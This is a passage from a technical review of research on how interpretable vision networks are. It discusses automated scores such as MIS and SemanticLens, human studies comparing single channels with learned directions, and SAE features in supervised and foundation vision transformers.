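Despite the correlation, a more accurate model need not be much harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues list the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and interpretability. The table shows six of them, with approximate numbers of parameters. "Full ImageNet" is the collection of about 14 million images from which the usual 1.28 million were drawn, and the models that used it were then trained further on the usual set.

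| Model | Parameters | Training images | Accuracy | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | ImageNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 26 million | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 22 million | full ImageNet | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 39 million | full ImageNet | 86.9% | 0.870 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 million | ImageNet | 86.4% | 0.870 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 million | full ImageNet | 88.1% | 0.864 |

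EVA-02 is 16.5 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, and its interpretability score is only 0.018 lower. These are the best cases, though, so they understate how much lower a typical accurate model scores.

Accuracy is also a poor proxy for size. A model may be accurate because it is large, or because it has a better architecture, more training images, a longer training schedule or larger input images. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the scores with input image size and found no trend. They did not compare them with the number of parameters or the amount of training data, so the negative correlation with accuracy doesn't show whether increasing either one lowers interpretability.

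The three CAFormer models, which use convolutions in their early stages and attention in their later ones, allow a cleaner comparison. The two B36 versions have the same architecture, and the one trained on about ten times as many images scores 0.006 lower. Among the versions trained on the full collection, the one with two and a half times as many parameters also scores 0.006 lower. Scoring every unit removes the sampling error, but training the same network twice could easily produce differences as large as these gaps. The comparisons suggest that size and data have little effect in either direction, but they involve only three models, all of which made the list because they scored well for their accuracy.

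The mix of layer types may also affect a model's score, since architectures contribute units from different types of layer. Linear layers scored highest on average, followed by convolution, batch normalization and layer normalization layers. These differences are small, but so are most of the differences between models.

Another way to separate size from architecture is to remove parts of a trained network. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet by deleting single weights, whole filters or the connections from some input channels. The share they removed did not correlate significantly with the MIS (correlation 0.092). One version, retrained after they removed 80% of its weights, reached 70.5% accuracy on ImageNet, which was higher than the original.

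Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found something similar with Network Dissection, an older method that checks how well units match concepts people have labelled in images. Pruning ResNet-50 did not lower its interpretability until it removed so many weights that the network's accuracy fell.

Pruning only partly tests the superposition argument, because it reduces the number of channels only when it deletes whole filters, not single weights or input connections. A pruned network also starts from features that a larger network learned, so it may differ from a small network trained from scratch.

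### Deeper and wider layers

The superposition argument also implies that a network's wider layers should have clearer units. Zimmermann and colleagues compared each layer's average score with its width and depth, both measured relative to the rest of its network. They sorted the layers into groups, 30 by depth and 5 by width, and correlated the group averages. The correlations across individual layers were much weaker. The table gives the rank correlations.

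| Layer type | Depth, groups | Depth, individual layers | Width, groups | Width, individual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution and linear | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Layer normalization | 0.85 | 0.45 | not given | not given |
| Group normalization | 0.00 | −0.03 | not given | not given |

Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between layers, so it shows the shape of a trend but exaggerates how well depth or width predicts a layer's score. With increasing depth, scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. Human scores for seven of the nine models showed little relation to depth, but a moderate trend could still exist, because 84 noisy scores per model would often miss it.

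Zimmermann and colleagues take the result for width as a hint that developers could make models more interpretable by widening layers instead of adding more. The evidence for this is weak. Later layers in convolutional networks tend to be wider, so the effect of width may partly be an effect of depth. The study also compares wide and narrow layers within the same network, which doesn't show the effect of widening every layer. The closest test is WideResNet-50, which ranked slightly below ResNet-50 on the standard task and slightly above it on the harder one.

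### The fall during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and computed its MIS after each one.

The score was above chance even before training. Many units seemed to depend on colour at that stage, judging by the images that activated them most. After one epoch the average score jumped to about 0.93, higher than for any of the 835 fully trained models. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. The jump came mainly from the later layers, and the early layers did not improve at first.

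They suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, for colours or basic shapes, because these already help a little. Blue in a picture makes a fish more likely, for example. Training would then replace them with more complex detectors that are harder for people to understand. Units with some of the largest drops fit this explanation. Their top images shared an easily recognised visual feature after the first epoch and something less clear-cut after the last.

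The number of units and the training images stayed the same throughout, so accuracy and interpretability can move in opposite directions without a change in scale. The correlation across the 835 models may have a similar cause, with more accurate networks relying on more complex features regardless of size. The decline is also hard to reconcile with the rising part of Olah's curve, where better models have crisper concepts.

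However, nobody has tested people on units in partly trained networks. The human answers used to calibrate and check MIS were all about units in finished networks.

von Rad and Seuffert found high scores in pruned networks that they had not retrained, some of which classified images no better than chance. They point out that a network that mostly distinguished colours could be useless as a classifier even though people could easily predict its units. The score measures how predictable the units are, and a network can raise it by learning less.

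### Weaknesses of the automated score

DreamSim is built from vision networks, including some trained in the same way as CLIP. If those networks and the network being tested both rely on a pattern that people don't notice, a unit could get a high MIS even if people can't make sense of it. This could favour CLIP models, but the bias is probably not large, because CLIP ViT-B/32 came last among the nine models from the human study. Other biases could affect whole classes of models, and no one has compared MIS with human answers for units in ResMLP or most of the other architectures in timm.

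Scoring millions of units makes chance errors very small but does not reduce errors that DreamSim makes consistently. A difference of 0.02 between two models can be highly statistically significant and still come from the kind of pictures their units respond to.

The program can also use the elimination shortcut. This shortcut helped people over six points more on one model than on another, and that gap is more than half the range of the 835 models' average scores. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report a baseline for the program. Measuring one for every model would only require replacing the strong references with uninformative images and rerunning the program.

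Zimmermann and colleagues average the similarities over all nine references, so MIS differs from human performance on polysemantic units. Suppose a unit responds to cars and cats, and its strong references show five cars and four cats. The strong query is a car, with a similarity of 0.6 to the car pictures and 0.2 to everything else. The query's average similarity to the strong references is 0.42, compared with 0.6 for a unit that responds only to cars. If all the other similarities are 0.2, *p* is 0.80 for the mixed unit and 0.92 for the car unit. A person would probably be right for both units. Klindt and colleagues' program, which uses only the closest reference, would also give the same result for both.

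MIS therefore penalises polysemantic units more than the human test does. This may be an advantage for someone studying superposition, but it is also a reason to expect some disagreement between MIS and the human results.

The main concern raised in the paper is that developers may train networks to score well on MIS. Such networks might score very highly yet remain hard for people to understand, and the high scores could give them an undeserved reputation for being trustworthy.

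### A measure that favours better models

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, reached a different conclusion about which models have clear units. Their SemanticLens method collects the images that activate each unit most (30 in their ImageNet experiments) and crops each image to the part that contributes to the unit's activation. A foundation model such as CLIP then converts each crop into a list of numbers. A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its lists.

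To measure polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues divide the crops into two clusters, add up the lists in each cluster and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. They chose this definition over an alternative that did worse in their user study. Suppose 15 of a unit's 30 crops show cats and 15 show cars, with a similarity of 0.8 between two crops of the same kind and 0.2 between a cat and a car. The unit's clarity is about 0.49 and its polysemanticity about 0.75. If all 30 crops showed cats, its clarity would be 0.8 and its polysemanticity about 0.02.

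They report that more accurate models with wider layers tend to have more units that respond to a single thing. By contrast, the older convolutional network VGG-16 has several polysemantic units. This doesn't show that interpretability increases with the number of parameters, because VGG-16 has about 138 million, more than five times as many as ResNet-50.

They also compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained more extensively than the other. The less trained version recognised both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat, using a unit that responded to mop-like textures. The better trained version had a unit specific to the Komondor. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more training led to lower scores.

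### Why the rankings disagree

The two methods most likely rank models differently because they measure different kinds of similarity. Suppose a unit responds to blue, and its top images show a fish, the sky and a car. MIS uses DreamSim, which is meant to capture how alike images look, so the shared colour should raise the unit's score. The SemanticLens clarity score mainly compares what the pictures show, and Dreyer and colleagues write that it is low when the examples contain many elements that seem unrelated at first. Units that detect simple features such as colour would then score well on MIS and badly on clarity, while units specific to one class would score well on both. Small or barely trained networks probably have more of these simple detectors, which would raise them in the MIS ranking and lower them in the clarity ranking. Nobody has tested this explanation by scoring the same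 units with both methods.

Klindt and colleagues ran their program with different similarity measures, based on colour, on LPIPS and on whether images have the same class label. How much groups of neurons improved on single ones depended on the measure, and the gain was largest for colour.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses photographs of birds to compare the raw outputs of DINO, a vision network trained without labels, with SAE features of the same layers on two automated scores. The raw outputs did better on a monosemanticity score, but the SAE features did better on a score for which a language model writes explanations and then predicts activations from them.

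The choice of layers probably contributes as well. MIS averages over almost the whole network, while Dreyer and colleagues tested whether units match the concepts people expect using the layer just before the output, where units are most likely to be specific to one class. But layer choice can't be the whole explanation, because MIS fell sharply during training for several units in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer.

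The human study could reliably detect differences of about 10 points or more between models, and the 835 MIS averages span only 11 points. Gaps of one or two points between typical models would have appeared as no difference, so the human results conflict with MIS less than they seem to.

These scores all average over individual units, so they don't measure whether the units differ from one another. A network in which a hundred units all respond to blue would get a high MIS. Dreyer and colleagues measure this redundancy as the average similarity between each unit and the unit most like it. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose two tests that again use DreamSim or LPIPS in place of people. The first is an odd-one-out task that measures how consistent a unit's top images are. The second is a version of that task that compares a set of units to estimate how many distinct concepts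 they cover. Issa, Liu and Klindt have not yet published a ranking of models, so it is unclear whether larger networks have more varied units.

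## The same test on learned directions instead of single units

All the model scores so far, human and automated, are averages over single units. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network spreads each feature over many units. If so, these averages depend on how the network arranges its features as well as on how recognisable the features are. Running the matching task on learned directions shows how much the arrangement matters.

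Colin and colleagues ran the same test on learned directions in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, the study that replicated the nine-model result for ResNet-50. The first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), covered only ResNet-50, and the 2026 revision added VGG16. The revised study has three online experiments with 481 participants, who gave 35 responses each, or 16,835 in total. The experiments covered 80 channels per network and one learned direction for each channel. Each participant judged only channels or only directions.

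### From a channel to a direction

For each channel, Colin and colleagues took the 300 photographs that activate it most and recorded how strongly each one activates every channel in the same layer. This gives a table *A* with a row for each photograph and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, whose product comes as close as possible to *A*:

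minimise ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖, with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the method minimises the overall error. Each column of *W* is a learned direction, a list with one weight per channel. Each row of *U* gives the strength of every direction in one photograph. Because no entry can be negative, the method can only add directions to build up a photograph's activations, so one direction can't cancel another.

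Suppose a layer has three channels, and the first responds to both cats and cars. A cat photograph produces the activations (4, 2, 0) and a car photograph (4, 0, 2). The first channel outputs 4 for both, so its output doesn't distinguish them. The factorisation could find the directions (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The cat activations are twice the first direction, and the car activations are twice the second. Ranking photographs by the first direction then puts only cats at the top.

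Each factorisation produced ten directions. Colin and colleagues wanted more directions than a channel was likely to have patterns, and expected the spare ones to absorb noise. To compare with the channel, they chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs. A direction chosen at random might have been noise, which would have biased the comparison against the directions. Choosing the one that mattered most to the network's predictions would have biased it in their favour, because the channels had not been selected that way. They ranked photographs by their activation along the chosen direction and used the ranking to build trials like those for the channels.

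### People did better on the directions

| Experiment | Single channels | Learned directions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard panels | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50, panels matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

On ResNet-50, people made about a fifth fewer mistakes on directions than on channels with the standard panels (*p* = 0.04) and over a third fewer with the matched panels (*p* < 0.001). On VGG16, they also made about a fifth fewer. In another experiment, which appeared in the 2024 version, participants saw synthetic images along with the photographs and scored 74.1% on channels and 80.0% on directions.

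The matched panels controlled for the semantic confound. If the directions' advantage had come from people sorting the images by subject, the control should have narrowed the gap. The gap widened instead, mainly because channels in the last of ResNet-50's four stages became much harder to predict, but the change was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

The gap also grew with depth, as directions became clearer in later layers while channels stayed about as hard. Colin and colleagues fitted a regression to the answers with standard panels, and for each step deeper into ResNet-50 the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.08 for directions and only 0.02 for channels. With matched panels, they rose by 0.07 for directions and fell by 0.02 for channels. In the nine-model study, the scores of ResNet-50's units also depended little on depth, which may reflect the nature of channels more than the features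 in later layers.

A direction could be easy to recognise and still play no part in what the network does. To test whether directions matter to the network, Colin and colleagues set a channel or direction to zero and measured how far the network's score for the image's class dropped. The average drop was larger for directions than for channels in every stage except the first. This comparison favours directions, because a direction involves many channels, and deleting it removes more of the layer's activity than deleting one channel. In the revision, Colin and colleagues claim more cautiously that directions are at least as relevant to the network's decisions as single channels.

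### How far directions line up with channels

If a network gave every feature its own channel, each learned direction would have one large weight and zeros elsewhere, and testing directions would give the same results as testing channels. Colin and colleagues measured how close the two networks come to this with Hoyer sparsity. For a direction *w* with *n* weights, it is

*H*(*w*) = (√*n* − ‖*w*‖₁/‖*w*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

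where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring signs, and ‖*w*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 1 when a single channel carries all the weight and 0 when all the channels carry equal weight.

In a layer with four channels, √*n* is 2 and the denominator is 1. The direction (5, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 5 and a length of 5, so *H* = 2 − 1 = 1. For (3, 4, 0, 0), the sum is 7 and the length is 5, so *H* = 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 4 and the length is 2, so *H* = 2 − 2 = 0.

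The directions scored 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so they don't line up very well with channels in either network, and they line up somewhat less in ResNet-50. In a layer of 512 channels, a direction that spread its weight evenly over 195 of them would score 0.40, and one that used 166 would score 0.45. The difference in the number of channels could be larger than that, because a direction that uses a fixed number of channels scores higher in a wider layer. ResNet-50 has layers of up to 2,048 channels, while VGG16's convolutional layers have at most 512.

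A low value doesn't prove superposition, because a network could have exactly as many features as channels and still spread every feature over many channels. Colin and colleagues say only that ResNet-50's lower value is "consistent with" features that are more distributed and potentially more superposed.

A study of AlexNet suggests that poor alignment matters even apart from superposition. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared the network's most important neurons with its most important principal components, which are the perpendicular directions where activations vary most. People in their user study found the principal components significantly more interpretable. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so the components can't give separate directions to features that outnumber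 the neurons. At least some of the components' advantage therefore probably comes from pointing in better directions.

### Why the choice of unit could change a ranking

Colin and colleagues argue that comparing models by their single units can hide real differences between them. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Networks often spread a feature over several channels, so a single channel can respond to a mixture of features.
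2. People find a mixture harder to recognise than a single feature, so mixing lowers a channel's score.
3. Some networks mix features more than others.
4. The channel test therefore takes more points off some networks than others, and a network's rank depends partly on mixing.
5. Learned directions undo the mixing, so ranking networks by their directions shows which one has the clearer features.

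Some evidence supports the claim that mixing lowers scores. Klindt and colleagues found that neurons which tend to be active at the same time as the rest of the population score lower on their automated measure, the interpretability index. They suggest that neurons which are active alone should be the interpretable ones. The higher scores for directions in all the experiments also support the claim. But mixing doesn't always lower scores, since people can do very well on a channel that responds to cats and cars if both appear among its references.

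On channels, ResNet-50 with matched panels practically tied with VGG16, but on learned directions it led by 3.6 points. ResNet-50's directions lined up less well with its channels than VGG16's did, so it had more to gain from testing directions instead of channels.

### How strong the evidence is

Whether ResNet-50 leads VGG16 depends on which ResNet-50 experiment is used. With standard panels, ResNet-50 scored about two points above VGG16 on both channels and directions, so the choice of unit would not change the ranking. The matched panels are probably the better test because they remove some of the semantic shortcut, but the ranking reverses only when they are used.

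Sampling error could also explain why ResNet-50 gained more than VGG16 from the switch to learned directions. The argument depends on this difference, which was 4.5 points (8.9 against 4.4). Dividing ResNet-50's gain by its *z*-value of 3.93 gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. If VGG16's gain is about as uncertain, the difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. With only two networks, the one with the lower alignment would show the larger gain half the time by chance.

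Another problem is that Colin and colleagues scored only the most common of the ten directions they found for each channel, so the test measures only how clear a channel's dominant pattern is. Suppose 180 of a channel's top 300 photographs show cats and 120 show cars. The chosen direction would probably represent cats, and its score would not measure how clear the car direction is. A network whose channels each mix one clear pattern with several unclear ones could therefore score very well.

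The procedure may also make the directions look clearer than they are. The factorisation groups photographs that activate the layer in similar ways. These photographs often look alike, so ranking them by one direction tends to produce a uniform set, which makes matching trials easy. The photographs used to find a direction can also appear in its trials. A dictionary fitted to the whole layer, on different photographs from those in the trials, would avoid most of these problems. It would also find features to which the chosen channel contributes only weakly. A dictionary built from that channel's strongest photographs is likely to miss these.

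These are still forced-choice scores, and their baselines, which reflect the elimination shortcut, differed between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 by more than ResNet-50's lead over VGG16 on directions. Measuring a baseline separately for each network and each kind of unit would show whether that lead is real.

This casts little doubt on the finding that people do better on directions than on channels within one network. The finding held in every experiment, and each comparison used the same network and started from the same channels. The ranking of the two networks is much less certain.

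### Sparse autoencoders and the automated score

Zimmermann and colleagues also looked at learned directions in their 2024 paper on the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), in an analysis they described as exploratory. In the main text they report "no systematic difference" between a model's original layer and two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). This seems to contradict the human results, but the details in their appendix conflict with those results much less.

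Most of the analysis covered one middle layer of GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues trained standard SAEs and a modified type called gated SAEs on it, with different numbers of directions and levels of sparsity. The gated SAEs kept more of the network's accuracy for a given sparsity, but the two types were about equally interpretable. All the SAEs scored between about 0.90 and 0.92. The layer's own channels averaged 0.912, so the SAEs offered no strong benefit in interpretability.

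They then tried standard SAEs on a layer from the second stage of ResNet-50, whose channels averaged only 0.854. These SAEs had ten times as many directions as the layer has channels. The table shows the results for several levels of sparsity.

| Directions active on average | MIS |
|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 |
| 138 | 0.908 |
| 99 | 0.916 |
| 60 | 0.919 |
| 41 | 0.922 |
| 35 | 0.918 |

All of these SAEs scored higher than the original channels. The largest gain, 0.068, is more than half the range of average scores across the 835 models. Scores mostly rose as the SAEs became sparser and levelled off below about 100 active directions. A sparser SAE usually reproduces less of the layer's activity, so some of the gain may come from leaving out what is hard to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much of its performance the network kept with the GoogLeNet SAEs but don't report this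 for the ResNet-50 SAEs.

So the two studies agree on ResNet-50, the only network both tested. GoogLeNet probably showed no gain because its layer had little room for improvement. Its channels already scored about as high as the best ResNet-50 SAE, and GoogLeNet had the highest average of all 835 models. If Colin and colleagues had tested GoogLeNet, they might have found a small gap too.

Other differences between the studies could also matter. Colin and colleagues sampled channels from 43 layers and found the largest gap in the deepest ones, while Zimmermann and colleagues tested one layer in each network, neither near the output. An SAE's score is an average over its directions, including rare and muddled ones, whereas Colin and colleagues picked one common direction per channel. MIS also penalises mixtures more than people do, which should make the gain from separating features look larger.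 Nobody has run the human task and the automated one on the same set of learned directions.

The appendix also offers some support for the argument about rankings, although Zimmermann and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The GoogLeNet layer scored 0.058 higher than the ResNet-50 layer when judged by channels, but this lead disappeared when they were judged by SAE directions, where both scored at most about 0.92. The ranking again depended on the type of unit, even with a different network, a different dictionary method and a program instead of people. However, the comparison covers only one layer from each network, and MIS may not distinguish well between layers that both score close to its practical maximum.

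### Could superposition hide an effect of scale?

The nine-model study tested channels and neurons, so its similar scores across models could mean either that the features in all nine networks are about equally recognisable or that differences in how much the units mix features cancel out differences in how clear the features are. The results for learned directions make the second explanation more credible.

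They don't show which way the cancellation would go. If extra units reduce superposition, as the argument for larger models assumed, the channel test favoured the larger networks, and the fact that they didn't score higher suggests that their features are harder to recognise. But if larger networks represent so many extra features that they mix them more, the test penalised them, and their features could be clearer than the scores indicate. Measuring Hoyer sparsity for all nine networks could help decide between these explanations, and it would need no human participants.

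Switching from single units to learned directions changed ResNet-50's score relative to VGG16's by 4.5 points, about the same as the uncertainty in the difference between any two models in the nine-model study. If other pairs are similar, mixing could hide a moderate benefit of scale but probably not one of 10 points or more. Nobody knows whether they are, and a vision transformer trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images may arrange its features quite differently from ResNet-50 and VGG16, which are both conventional convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

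The one ranking that changed doesn't favour larger models either. ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG16 on learned directions, although VGG16 has more than five times as many parameters. ResNet-50 is deeper and more accurate, so its lead would fit the idea that better networks have clearer features, but not the idea that more parameters produce them. Both networks learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of training set size. Testing that would require comparing learned directions from models trained on far more images with those from a conventionally trained model of the same size.

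## Pointing at and naming the features of larger pretrained models

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares six vision transformers, four of them trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Colin and colleagues used SAEs to find learned directions in each model. They call these directions features because each should stand for one feature. They then tested whether people could point to where a feature was active in a new photograph (localizability) and describe in words what it represented (semanticity). Neither task allows the elimination shortcut they had found in the forced-choice task.

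Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, which means they learned to assign labels to photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers pretrain on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four foundation models are the same size as ViT-B.

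Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that researchers have put almost all their effort into comparing explanation methods and little into finding out whether people understand newer models any better.

### Features from the same 559 photographs

Colin and colleagues looked only at each network's final representation. They trained one SAE per network on the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, with ten times as many directions as the layer has dimensions. That makes 3,840 directions for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other networks, whose layers are twice as wide.

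Features drawn at random from two networks may have quite different functions, so Colin and colleagues used a shared set of photographs to choose more comparable ones. They took one photograph from each of the 559 broader classes that ImageNet's 1,000 labels belong to. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the frozen network's output as its input, and found the three features that contributed most to its prediction for each photograph. This gives up to 1,677 trials per model.

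One feature can matter for many photographs, so the number of different features was smaller. After Colin and colleagues removed features that are active on most images, the count ranged from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in ViT-B. They tested about 5,900 features in all, compared with fewer than 800 units in the nine-model study.

The researchers chose to cover many features rather than collect many answers about a few because of a pilot on 80 DINOv2 neurons. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the pilot data and measured how much the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied. The standard deviation was 0.029 with 10 neurons, 0.014 with 30, and 0.006 with 60. It was 0.028 with all 80 neurons but only three answers about a single image for each.

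The figure for 60 neurons is too optimistic, because the average of 60 neurons sampled from 80 must be close to the average of all 80. The pilot's numbers imply a standard deviation of about 0.1 between neurons' scores. The average of 60 neurons drawn from the whole network would therefore typically differ from the network's true average by 0.1/√60, or about 0.013. With 1,000 features, that error falls to about 0.003.

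### Scoring a click

In a pointing trial, the participant sees an explanation of the feature: a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph that highlights where the feature is. The participant then clicks where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph shown below.

The heatmaps come from a method called RISE, which hides random parts of a photograph many times and records which visible parts go with a high activation. Colin and colleagues also made a heatmap for the new photograph, kept it hidden from the participant, and used it to score the participant's click.

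Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

A click scores about 0 on the weakest spot, 0.5 on a spot of average strength, and 1 on the strongest spot. Suppose the feature is a turtle's eye, so most of the photograph has a low value and *m* is 0.75. A click near the eye, on a pixel with *p* = 0.95, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20/0.25 = 0.9. A click on the grass, with *p* = 0.30, scores 0.5 × 0.30/0.75 = 0.2.

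A model's localizability is the median score over its trials, multiplied by 100. If *m* were always 0.75, a localizability of 86 would mean that the typical click landed in the top 7% of the photograph, and 71 would mean about the top 15%.

The formula fixes the score of an average spot, but not the average score of a random click. Colin and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that random clicks score 0.5 on average, and dropped this from the revision. The average for a uniformly random click works out to 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.5 when *m* is 0.5 but only 0.375 for the turtle's eye. Features confined to a small area therefore have a lower chance level, so the formula slightly penalises models that have many of them.

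People who don't understand a feature will also probably click on the main object rather than at random. This is often a good guess, because the features were those that mattered most for classifying that photograph. A control group that clicked without seeing any explanation would show how many points such guessing adds to each model's score.

### Scoring a description

In the naming task, participants saw the same kind of explanation, wrote one sentence about what the feature represents, and rated their confidence. Colin and colleagues used about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the hardest to the easiest to locate, and analysed 4,470 descriptions.

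They scored each description for plausibility with CLIP, which can compare text with images. They cropped a 96 by 96 pixel square around the heatmap's peak in each of the nine strongest photographs, then averaged the cosine similarity between the description and the nine squares. Cropping favours more detailed descriptions. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" fitted the whole photographs equally well, but the longer description fitted the squares better.

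These similarities are low even for good descriptions. They mostly lie between 0.13 and 0.35, and a description paired with the images of a different feature gets about 0.19.

The other measure, agreement, compares the descriptions that different people wrote for the same feature, using a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Both measures can give a wrong description a high score. If a feature responds to feathers and its photographs all show birds, people who all write "bird" will agree perfectly, and their description will match the images quite well.

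Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and kept the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials and all four attention checks, and finished in a normal time. These participants gave about 13,400 responses, and 228 of the 377 did the pointing task.

### The supervised ViT-B came out ahead

| Model | How it learned | Localizability | Plausibility | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
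| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 80.0% |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on both measures, and Colin and colleagues report that the differences are significant (*p* < 0.001). The localizability gaps range from 6 to 15 points. The plausibility gaps are small in raw terms, but they should be measured from the chance level of 0.19. ViT-B scored 0.083 above chance and SigLIP 0.063, about a quarter less.

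The first version of the paper claimed that every foundation model scored below both supervised models. The revision claims only that foundation models score below the supervised model of their own size. On localizability, DINOv3 and CLIP trail ViT-S by less than a point.

Localizability and plausibility correlated at 0.84 across the six models. Pointing and writing are very different tasks, so this agreement makes it less likely that the ranking comes from a quirk of either one. A problem could still affect both tasks, since they used the same SAEs and the same kind of explanation.

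### Changing the heatmaps, the features and the judge

The pointing score relies on the RISE heatmap to show correctly where a feature is. Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, another method that disturbs parts of the image. They also trained a second SAE on each model from a different random starting point and recalculated the scores using only stable features, those with a close match in the second SAE.

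| Model | RISE heatmaps | HSIC heatmaps | RISE, stable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 |

They conclude that the main pattern doesn't depend on RISE. This holds for DINOv2 and SigLIP, which still score 9 and 16 points below ViT-B with the HSIC heatmaps. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrinks from more than 6 points to about 1.5, and both overtake ViT-S. The conclusion that these two foundation models are harder to understand than ViT-B therefore depends on the heatmap method.

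The scores for stable features are more reassuring, because none moved by more than 3.3 points. But the test for stability was fairly loose, since a feature passed if its cosine similarity to some feature in the second SAE was above 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. Even so, only about half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3 passed, compared with 84% in DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability.

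Another possible problem is that the SAEs captured some networks more fully than others. They reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations of both supervised models, 73% for CLIP, 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that this can't explain their result, because the models whose activations were reproduced best don't have the clearest features.

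But poorer reproduction could also raise the scores, if an SAE that reproduces less of a layer leaves out the parts that are hardest to understand. The three models with the poorest reproduction had the three highest localizability scores, and the correlation between reproduction and localizability across all six models is about −0.76. The supervised models' features may look clear partly because their SAEs left out more of the layer. However, ViT-S and ViT-B had almost identical reproduction, and their scores still differed by 5.7 points.

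One of the six models, CLIP ViT-B/16, also judged the descriptions. Colin and colleagues rescored every description with six other models that compare images with text. The supervised ViT-B beat the four foundation models under every judge, and SigLIP was always last, even when SigLIP was the judge. CLIP was the best foundation model when a version of CLIP did the scoring, but it scored well below both DINO models when the judge was BLIP, a model with a different design.

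Automated scores from another group give a different order. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* measured how well a language model's explanations predict activations in DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary ViT, using three types of SAE. Averaged over the paper's three datasets, the ViT's score was never the highest. SigLIP scored highest with the simplest type of SAE and lowest with another. The ViT scored lowest with the type that Colin and colleagues used.

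Those scores were close to zero for that type of SAE, and the study checked its method against only 16 people and two features, so it doesn't overturn the human result. But it suggests that a ranking of models can change with the type of SAE, and Colin and colleagues tried only one.

### Do more capable models have less interpretable features?

Colin and colleagues compared the scores with three tests of capability: classifying ImageNet photographs, segmentation (labelling every part of a scene) and perceptual grouping (working out which patches belong to the same object). Localizability correlated with these at −0.48, −0.54 and 0.12, and plausibility at −0.60, −0.77 and 0.09. None of the correlations was significant, and Colin and colleagues describe the relationship as "neither a tradeoff nor a free lunch".

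Six models are too few to support that. A correlation across six points must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would usually miss even a fairly strong tradeoff. All the correlations with classification and segmentation were negative, and −0.48 is close to the −0.50 that Zimmermann and colleagues found between accuracy and MIS across 835 models.

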